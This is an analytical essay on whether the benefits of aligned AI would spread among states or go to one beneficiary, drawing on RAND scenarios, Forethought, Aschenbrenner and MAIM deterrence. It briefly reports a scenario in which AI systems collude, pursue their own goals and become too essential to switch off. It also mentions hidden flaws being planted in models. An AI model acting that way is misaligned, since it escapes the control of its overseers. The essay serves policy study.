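# The distribution of gains from safe AI among states and the risk of a single beneficiary

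## What solving alignment settles and what it leaves open

Much of the research on advanced AI is about whether people can keep it under control. The distribution of gains is a separate problem. Even if AI does what its operators intend and no disaster follows, the gains could go to one state, one company, a small group of people, or most of the world. The problem is somewhat urgent because many American politicians and executives already describe AI as a race against China, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one party can win such a race.

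Alignment here means that an AI system does what its operators intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Definitions differ slightly. Rendall and colleagues require performance at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while RAND Europe (2025), the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, counts only economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all of this work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over improving AI and progress speeds itself up, which is called an intelligence explosion.

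The leader is the state or bloc ahead in AI, and the follower is the one behind it. In most of the literature, these are the United States and China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the period when only one of the two has AGI as a separate phase, with distinct choices for both governments.

### Aligned to whom

If alignment means doing what operators intend, a system can be aligned whether it serves a hospital, a tax office or a secret police. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the side effects on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals fit those of society more broadly, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds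 a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model is directly aligned because it does exactly what Mark wanted, but the polarisation it causes means it is not socially aligned.

Direct and social alignment also call for different remedies. Korinek and Balwit identify three ways direct alignment can fail: the operator may not have worked out what she wants, may fail to convey it to the system, or may convey it well and still get the wrong actions. More careful design can help with all three, but not with Mark's case, where the conflict is between him and everyone else. For that, Korinek and Balwit turn to laws, norms and markets. Assuming that AI is safe therefore means assuming direct alignment, but it assumes nothing about social alignment beyond the absence of catastrophe.

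Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, and they note that these could be different parties. When a system is used across borders, they often would be. For example, a hospital in Nairobi might rent an AGI from an American company. The system would faithfully follow the hospital's instructions, but the company would decide whether the hospital could keep using it and at what price, and the American government might make that decision for the company. Even if every link in this chain were perfectly aligned, whoever could withdraw the service would still have final control.

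Some researchers doubt that alignment could ever be solved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human intentions and values do not supply a unique, fixed target, and that no one can verify a model's alignment once and for all. If that is right, supposing that alignment is solved is an idealisation, but it is still useful. If gains would concentrate in one place even with perfectly obedient systems, then making real systems more obedient will not spread them.

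Solving alignment may even make the problem worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one hands unparalleled power to the humans who control it, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. The argument assumes from the start that AGI is powerful enough to dominate all of humanity, and its conclusion depends on that assumption. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raises a similar worry in the constitution it wrote for its models, parts of which appear in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). The constitution lists among the most catastrophic outcomes an illegitimate seizure of global power by a group of humans using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself". A leading developer therefore takes the danger seriously on paper, but this does not show that anything would stop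 it.

### Income, security and control

Who gains also depends on what counts as a gain. People may get higher incomes and better health. States may become more secure against their rivals. Some party may also gain control over how the future is decided, including who sets the rules for new weapons, who may use the resources of space, and who gets access to the best systems and on what terms. Each of these gains can occur without the others, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

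The standard distinction in international relations theory between absolute and relative gains helps with the first two. The Open University's free course *China and the USA* explains that a state that cares about absolute gains asks whether it is better off than before, while one that cares about relative gains asks whether it gained more than the other party.

Take two countries, A and B, each with an income of 100. AGI arrives, and A's income rises to 1,000 while B's rises to 200.

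| | Before | After | Absolute gain | Share of joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 1,000 | +900 | from 50% to 83% |
| Country B | 100 | 200 | +100 | from 50% to 17% |

B is twice as rich, and its people can afford medicines and schools that were out of reach. On income alone, nobody has lost. Yet B's share of the joint income has fallen by 33 percentage points, and A's has risen by the same amount. Shares always add up to 100%, so relative gains, measured as changes in share, must sum to zero however fast both countries grow.

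B has a practical reason to mind A's larger gain, because B could become twice as rich and still end up far weaker relative to A. Suppose each country spends 3% of its income on its armed forces, and a given sum buys about the same military strength in both. Before AGI, each has an income of 100 and spends 3. Afterwards, A's income is 1,000 and B's is 200, so A spends 30 and B spends 6. B would have to raise its military budget to 15% of income to match A. If A chose to spend a fifth of its income, B could match it only by spending its entire income.

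Realists, who put survival at the centre of state behaviour, see this as the normal condition of world politics. Kenneth Waltz, whom the Open University course quotes, held that even large absolute gains for both sides do not bring cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Two papers qualify this claim. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the concern to the constraints states face, whereas earlier theorists had attributed it to fixed preferences. In the example, B might live happily beside a country five times its size if A had no profitable way of using its wealth against B, but might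 panic if A did.

Both qualifications are less reassuring for AI. The contest among the leaders is close to a two-actor one, where Snidal found the obstacle to be real, and military uses of AI could loosen the constraints that make a richer neighbour tolerable. Relative gains are less of a concern for most other countries. According to the Open University course, even many realists expect them to weigh heavily mainly against a powerful and antagonistic rival. But friendly states still have some concern about falling behind. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a product of a spring 2025 workshop that a Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office, lists relative economic and military decline through slow adoption of AI among the security risks that governments should prepare for.

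Control is harder to quantify. A country can be rich and safe within its borders and still have no say in decisions that bind it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note on what might follow if a single project builds AGI first, distinguishes the three kinds of gain without naming them. It recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits (income) and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty (security), but it expresses reluctance to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project (control).

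### Where the power could end up

The best-known scenarios for a world after AGI come from RAND. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and wrote eight scenarios. They chose the scenarios for the size of their impact and state that these are not predictions. They sort them by how centralised AGI development is and by the result for the United States: it gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or development halts. They treat alignment as an assumption within particular scenarios. Sorting the scenarios by alignment instead, and leaving out the two in which development halts, gives a table that better shows who gains.

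| | Power is concentrated | Power is dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment succeeds** | *The New '90s.* The US government and American companies build AGI in close partnership. Others trail by more than a year. The United States decides who has access and how the benefits spread. | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.* Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build reliable AGI, and defence keeps pace with attack. |
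| **Alignment fails** | *The AGI Coup.* A few companies rush out systems that coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become too essential to switch off. | *The Wild Frontier.* AGI is cheap and spreads to states, companies and criminals. Some systems malfunction dangerously, and governments lose their grip. |

In the bottom row, the main beneficiary may not be human. Pavel and colleagues note that in the AGI Coup, the developers neither control the technology nor benefit from the future it creates. The Wild Frontier fits its cell less well, because much of the damage there comes from systems that do exactly what a criminal or a hostile government asks.

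If alignment is solved, only the top row remains, and its two cells differ less than their labels suggest. In RAND's coalition scenario, several powers hold AGI, but the United States and its allies restrict rivals' access to chips and data, and the gap between the two camps widens. RAND's Cold War 2 scenario is closer to an even split, with the United States and China holding roughly equivalent AGI and living in constant fear of war. But this split is between only two countries and offers little to the other 190 or so. The leading country in the concentrated cell need not be the United States. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China reaches that position, partly by putting AGI to use across its society faster and partly by selling surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad.

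*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that neither concentrated nor wide access to AI is automatically safe. Concentration alone does not establish that permanent disempowerment would follow, and anyone who claims it does has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Forethought offers such an explanation for the top-left cell. Whoever first builds an AGI that can be aligned must decide what to align it to, and the obvious arrangement gives the final say to the project's governing board or, in a private company, perhaps to the chief executive. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence and, unless others check it quickly, could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. It would then be a de facto world government, whatever its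 legal form. It might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that "would be the project's choice", because no vote, court or rival army could force it to.

According to the note, this would require an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and possible without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can step in. Foreign governments might threaten war, or cut off the components needed to make chips, until the leader shares its models. The note is labelled as work in progress, and it does not argue for its claim that an intelligence explosion is fairly likely. A CNAS study is more sceptical about the step from technology to power. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and the study expects that this would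 sometimes fail.

### Taking everything and deciding who gets what

A single beneficiary is one state, firm or small group that captures nearly all of the gains, or holds the power to decide who receives them. In the first case, A keeps its 1,000 and B perhaps stays at 100. In the second, A might share its gains. If B earned 200 itself and A sent it 400 a year, each country would have 600 to spend. Their incomes would be equal, but two thirds of B's would depend on a decision that A makes every year. If the two quarrelled over a border or a vote, A could put B back at 200 by stopping the payments, without using force.

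The New '90s, a scenario from Pavel and colleagues, is a world of this second kind. The United States shares access and benefits selectively, from a position of control. Most people on Earth could be far richer than they are today, so this world should not be counted as equal to the one in which A keeps everything. But rising incomes would not show that power had spread.

How many people the single beneficiary represents also matters. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a system that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more order of magnitude. By that comparison, the great danger is autocracy, and a coalition of democracies secures most of what a global democracy would. This is a reasonable way to measure the diversity of views behind a decision,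 but it is a poor guide for income and security, because the last order of magnitude contains most of the people alive.

Whether a single beneficiary appears depends first on whether one actor can win that much. It might do so through a decisive strategic advantage, or more quietly through what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. If one actor can, it remains open whether it would share the gains, whether anyone could believe its promise to share beforehand, and whether expectations about this change what governments do now. There is some sign that they do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, in which the participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response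 that would have meant short-circuiting the government's normal processes.

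## Whether the first safe superintelligence would let one state dominate

The most direct way for one state to take nearly all the gains from AI would be to overpower everyone else. That would require what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority that lets a project achieve "complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis). Bostrom treats whether the project would use this advantage as a separate question. If it did, it might form what he calls a singleton. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) explains this as one decision-making body for the whole world, strong enough to solve every major coordination problem.

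Complete domination is a demanding standard. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage is relative to what everyone else has, and that dominating the world may take far more than being able to destroy it. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other today, but neither dominates the other. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a narrower test. A state has the advantage if it could stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and might plausibly choose to do so. This test is easier to pass because keeping a rival's laboratories shut takes much less than governing its population.

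For a state to reach this position through AI, four things have to be true:

1. The leader's AI improves faster than the follower can catch up.
2. The leader turns its better AI into enough military and cyber power to disarm its rivals.
3. The rivals can neither copy the AI nor stop the leader in time.
4. The leader is able and willing to use its power.

The empirical questions are whether a lead widens, whether it yields usable weapons and whether rivals can copy it. Intentions also affect whether a rival would risk war to stop the leader and whether the leader would strike. They are harder to study and can change when a new government takes office.

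### Who expects this

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, is an early and influential statement of the argument. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years would then be decisive, and that even a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. According to Pimpale, many people in the technology industry and government read the series.

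*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps and places Aschenbrenner's view in the "dominance doctrine". Adherents of this doctrine believe that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others and will be able to control the AI. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect people to lose control of it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing any weapon that lets one actor prevail over the rest. The boundaries between the camps are not sharp, and many experts hedge between them.

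People in the extinction camp mostly do not dispute that superintelligence could defeat everyone else, but they object that no government would be in charge of it. Assuming that AI is safe removes this objection, because it means the operators stay in charge. The remaining disagreement is between supporters of the dominance and replacement doctrines, over how powerful the technology will be and how quickly it will arrive.

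Mateusz distinguishes the theoretical claim that some possible AI might give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the practical claim that the United States could build such an AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. One can consistently accept the theoretical claim and doubt the practical one, and nearly all the evidence bears on the practical claim.

### What a few months' lead is worth

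The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that, once one begins, any gap between the leader and the others could only grow. Shortages of chips or electricity might slow the explosion, although AI might also ease those shortages, for instance by designing faster chips.

Current leads in AI capability are short. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it had widened slightly since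 October 2025.

On cyber tasks, the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

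Other results suggest the leaders are further ahead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model that outperformed GLM-5.2, fell well short of the best American models at offensive cyber tasks. The two findings need not conflict, because a few months can produce a wide performance gap when the leaders are improving quickly. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

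None of these figures directly measures the gap between the United States and China, and laboratories in both countries may have better models than the ones they publish. Still, a true lead of many years would be surprising.

How much a short lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure capability, and that the follower repeats the leader's progress *L* months later. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower.

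| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

The claim that a lead of only a few months could be decisive rests on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead eventually makes the leader 16 times as capable.

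The follower is still only four months behind. The ratio takes four months to climb to 16, and by then the follower has reached the point where the leader's progress sped up. If the leader's progress later slows, the gap closes again. To dominate, the leader must therefore either do something irreversible while it is far ahead or lengthen its lead, which is a much stronger requirement than being 16 times better on an arbitrary scale.

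Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, doubts that AI will break the usual pattern in which technology spreads. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that a small company could take over, but a weaker one for a superpower. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold rise in productivity to match everyone else combined, provided nobody else improved.

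The jump may also not be sudden. Grace quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. Pimpale thinks that AI built like today's language models, which need lengthy training, would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects might be accelerating together. If so, a runaway lead is possible but not the expected outcome of a race as close as the present one.

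### From better AI to usable force

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison works for a lead of years, but not obviously for a lead of months. If AI compressed a century of military progress into ten years, each year would bring ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the coalition's advantage over Iraq, while a lead of four months would equal a little over three years. Aschenbrenner says the compression would take less than a decade, but progress would have to be six times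 faster than in this example for a four-month lead to equal even 20 years.

New weapons also have to be physically built and deployed. Pimpale reports the objection that building them may require physical experiments and a great deal of power, that armed forces may struggle to integrate them, and that they may not work properly in the field. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build robot factories, which would produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He may be right, but that industrial build-up sounds like it would take years. Hacking suits a short lead better because software needs no factory, and he suggests that superhuman hacking alone could shut down an older military.

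A state that can win battles may not get its way. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas suggest the opposite. In a discussion of Grace's guide, one reader argued that a few hundred men overthrowing large empires twice could hardly be a fluke, while others replied that imported diseases and many local rebels had helped the Spaniards.

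The American failures are strong evidence that a leading state would fail if it tried to remake other societies in its own image, but weaker evidence that it would fail if it only tried to close its rivals' data centres.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A leader facing China or Russia has to deal with nuclear weapons. Under mutually assured destruction, neither side attacks because the victim would have enough warheads left to inflict unbearable damage in return. Pimpale lists the ways this deterrence could fail. The victim's leaders might be dead or unwilling to retaliate, the attack might have destroyed their weapons, or the attacker might have shelters or missile defences good enough to make retaliation bearable.

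Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a country's nuclear deterrent in several ways. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding. Millions of tiny drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks this would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack on its launchers would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads ready to fire.

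Even small failures could be disastrous for the attacker. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 25. If missile defence then stops nine out of ten, two or three still get through, and each could destroy the centre of a city. The attacker would also have to trust these percentages without ever having rehearsed the whole operation against a real opponent. An AI that does exactly what its operators want could honestly assess the chances of success for them, but it may well report that nobody knows.

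The victim would also respond, perhaps by building more missiles or scattering them more widely, and if it were only a few months behind, it would have very capable AI to help. I therefore expect nuclear deterrence to survive the arrival of superintelligence, though perhaps not if one side stays far ahead for ten years.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. This is the hardest historical case to reconcile with the argument that the first safe superintelligence would let one state dominate, because the US lead lasted far longer than any current lead in AI and no other state had a comparable weapon.

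One explanation is that the advantage was never decisive. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. This reader argued that losing a few cities might not have crippled it, and might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe.

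The other explanation is restraint. According to Pimpale, several American hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war while the American advantage lasted, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower objected to the expected number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." But he became president in 1953, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so his remark is better evidence of how American leaders thought about such wars than of why the United States started none before 1949.

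The United States also tried to lock in its position peacefully through the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that America's allies could easily outvote his own, securing American dominance for a generation. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were passing American secrets to their country's bomb programme.

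Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence acting for itself would be less hesitant than people. Most people would not stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, for example, but an AI might. This matters less if the AI is safe, because the decision stays with cautious human operators. But AI could also remove some of their reasons for caution. A government unwilling to kill millions might be willing to disable a rival's missiles with hardly any deaths, and the threat alone might be enough.

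Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to overthrow their own government. If this happened in a democracy, voters and legislatures would have little power left to restrain the state.

### Copying the leader

The follower might escape domination by getting the same AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research in the United States as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner also expected China to be able to steal the key algorithms, or even the finished model, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. This is in tension with his claim that the leader would dominate, because if security is as bad as he says, theft could suddenly end the lead.

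A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models. Aschenbrenner was less sure that the shortage would hold China back. In 2024 he judged Huawei's Ascend 910B chip to be only two to three times worse for the money than a comparable Nvidia chip, and he noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In his account, China would steal the algorithms and build the computing power to run them. The leader's best hope of keeping its advantage is therefore to have both tight security and a large stock of chips before the intelligence explosion begins.

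### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A follower that cannot copy the leader might try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that if one state tried to build superintelligence alone, rival great powers would attack its data centres, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. Because states would know this, none could expect a bid for sole control to succeed. The three called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction. They think it already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

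Delaney restates the argument with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Delaney thinks China is about 70% likely to expect this. If it does, it must then delay American AI by at least six months, which he puts at 60%. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war, which he also puts at 60%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%.

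These are one researcher's judgements, but the six-month threshold is worth comparing with the leads that AISI and Epoch measured. A six-month delay would erase a four-month lead if it affected only the leader. The remaining 75% includes cases in which China never feels threatened because it is keeping up, so it is not the chance that the United States would dominate.

Delaney collects several problems raised by critics at RAND and elsewhere, along with the replies. One problem is detection. China might misread what it sees because many influential people there doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence, and even good spies cannot predict the effects of a technology that nobody has used before. On the other hand, weak American security would make a large project hard to hide, and China has strong reasons to watch.

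Sabotage makes most sense if the intelligence explosion lasts for months or years, because a sudden breakthrough could give China no chance to react, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks an explosion of that length is likely enough, given how steady progress has been so far.

Even then, it is hard to say what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but handing AI research over to AI is gradual, and the United States could add computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew none ever would. China could also make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

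The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. American data centres serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow down AI might look like the start of a larger war. China might hold back for fear of retaliation, especially if the United States had promised it in advance. The United States might also dismiss China's threats as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The reply is that both governments would badly want to avoid a nuclear war, and that China would probably agree to slow its own AI in return. This is plausible, but it relies on good judgement during a crisis.

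Sabotage might also fail if the United States moved its work into hardened underground sites or spread it over many places. But computing power is currently concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and burying it would take money and time, during which China might catch up. China might also claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models. If the Americans could not rule this out, they might hesitate to use those models in their own weapons.

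MAIM is thus a real obstacle to domination, but a trailing state could not count on it. It also depends on what states believe, so if China wrongly thought it was about to lose everything, it might attack a project that could never have given the United States a decisive advantage.

### If one of the conditions fails

The four conditions are not independent. A very fast intelligence explosion would enlarge the leader's advantage, speed up its weapons research and leave rivals less time to react, while a slow one would weaken all three effects. Multiplying separate probabilities for each condition could therefore underestimate the chance of domination.

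If the follower keeps pace or copies the leader, several states end up with similar AI. Mateusz thinks this could resemble the Cold War, with proxy conflicts and neither side daring to strike first, but with more destructive weapons. The race would then have made both sides less safe without producing a winner.

If the leading state pulls ahead but cannot disarm its rivals, its advantage falls short of domination. It might win a war at heavy cost, or negotiate better terms while still having to compromise. Its rivals would keep their independence but perhaps get little of the new income, since a leader can grow far richer than everyone else without going to war. If rivals sabotage its AI, the result might be an agreement to slow down or a war between nuclear powers.

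A leading state that could dominate others but chose not to would still be a single beneficiary, even if it never used force. Other countries might keep their governments and receive generous help, as they did from the United States after 1945. But unlike the United States then, the leading state could change its mind later without fearing that others were about to catch up.

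## Whether one country could outgrow the rest without conquest

A country could also end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest of the world for long enough. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the leader in AI could do this. His conclusions are tentative, and he deliberately leaves out military action by or against the leader.

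Growth alone would not overcome nuclear deterrence. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still cannot dictate to Russia. A country could gain mostly income from outgrowing the rest, along with the influence that money buys.

### Why size could start to matter for growth

The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same steady rate for a century, the American economy will still be eight times the size. Under ordinary exponential growth, shares of world output stay fixed unless growth rates differ.

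AGI could change this by making labour something that an economy can produce. Today a country that doubles its output does not get twice as many workers. But if AI did the thinking and robots did the manual work, a country could spend its extra output on more of both, and these would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, which Davidson calls superexponential growth. He illustrates it with this formula:

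Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant, the same for every country. At any moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Under the formula, output goes to infinity at time 1/(kY₀), the blow-up point. No real economy could reach infinite output, so the formula is useful only until limits on energy, materials or technology slow growth.

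Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If the larger bloc initially grows at 3% a year, its modeled output becomes infinite after about 33 years.

| Time elapsed before the larger bloc's blow-up | Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
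| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% a year |
| 50% | 17 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 6% a year |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% a year |
| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% a year |

The two blocs seem to diverge very little for the first 17 years. Nearly all of the divergence comes at the end, when the larger bloc is growing at rates no country has ever sustained. The smaller bloc never gets poorer, and its output almost triples.

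Davidson also explains the result as a time lag. At 3% growth, an economy that is 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same path, the lag stays at 14 years but, like a lead in AI capability, matters more as growth speeds up. Once the leader has doubled its output every two years for 14 years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large as the other economy.

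Whether growth will speed up at all is disputed, and Davidson admits that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate it much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the disagreement. William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in past economic data and concluded that growth rates of 20% a year are at least a century away. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.9% to American GDP over ten years. However, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed a range of economic models and found that many of them allow dramatic increases in growth, particularly if AI lets capital replace labour.

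*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the predicted paths after AGI as "radically assumption-sensitive". Much depends on bottlenecks. Even unlimited engineers will not help an economy much if it cannot build power stations any faster. Nordhaus's data come from economies without AGI, so they cannot rule out acceleration. But the bottom row of the table needs growth 15 times faster than the 20% that he thought was a century away, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal result of inventing AGI.

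### Trade and self-sufficiency

The blocs in this example do not trade with each other, but real countries do, and countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the countries that produce the rest, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader would first need more than half of world output, alone or with partners.

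He thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world without conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The same increase would raise China's share from about 20% to two thirds.

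The comparison with Britain is weak. Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very low base, and Britain was conquering an empire for much of that time, whereas the leader in AI is supposed to grow without conquest. The argument also requires a country's lead in AI to carry it past half of world output before its size starts to help.

A coalition might not have to wait for growth to give it most of world output. Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. He counts the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. If any one of them left, the others would produce less than half.

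A majority this thin would also take a long time to matter. In Davidson's formula, a bloc that starts with 50.5% has only 55% after 90% of the time to its blow-up, and 75% after 99%. Small differences in how well each side used AI would easily outweigh the effect of size.

No country can make everything it needs, either. The semiconductor supply chain runs through many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more chips. Davidson answers that a leader might accept the lost output. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60% of world output would still have 60%. When economies double at least every year, the losses might not last long. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that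 keep it growing faster than everyone else.

The argument is weakest in assuming that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader's output is 60 and everyone else's combined is 40. If the break cuts the leader's output to a third and everyone else's only to a half, each side has 20 and the leader no longer has a majority. The outcome depends on who holds the parts that are hardest to replace, and several of those are outside both the United States and China.

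### Copying as a brake

Countries behind the technological frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have already invented, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. The leader would have to discover everything for itself, while the others could copy its discoveries. Davidson considers this the most convincing objection to his argument.

AI has already spread this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own on its outputs, and a foreign competitor can buy a robot and take it apart.

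Private companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI company could earn a great deal by advising German manufacturers, who have the factories, machines and skilled workers that it lacks. The manufacturers would then build the new robots in Germany, and some of the knowledge would stay there. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, even if the United States is far ahead in AI.

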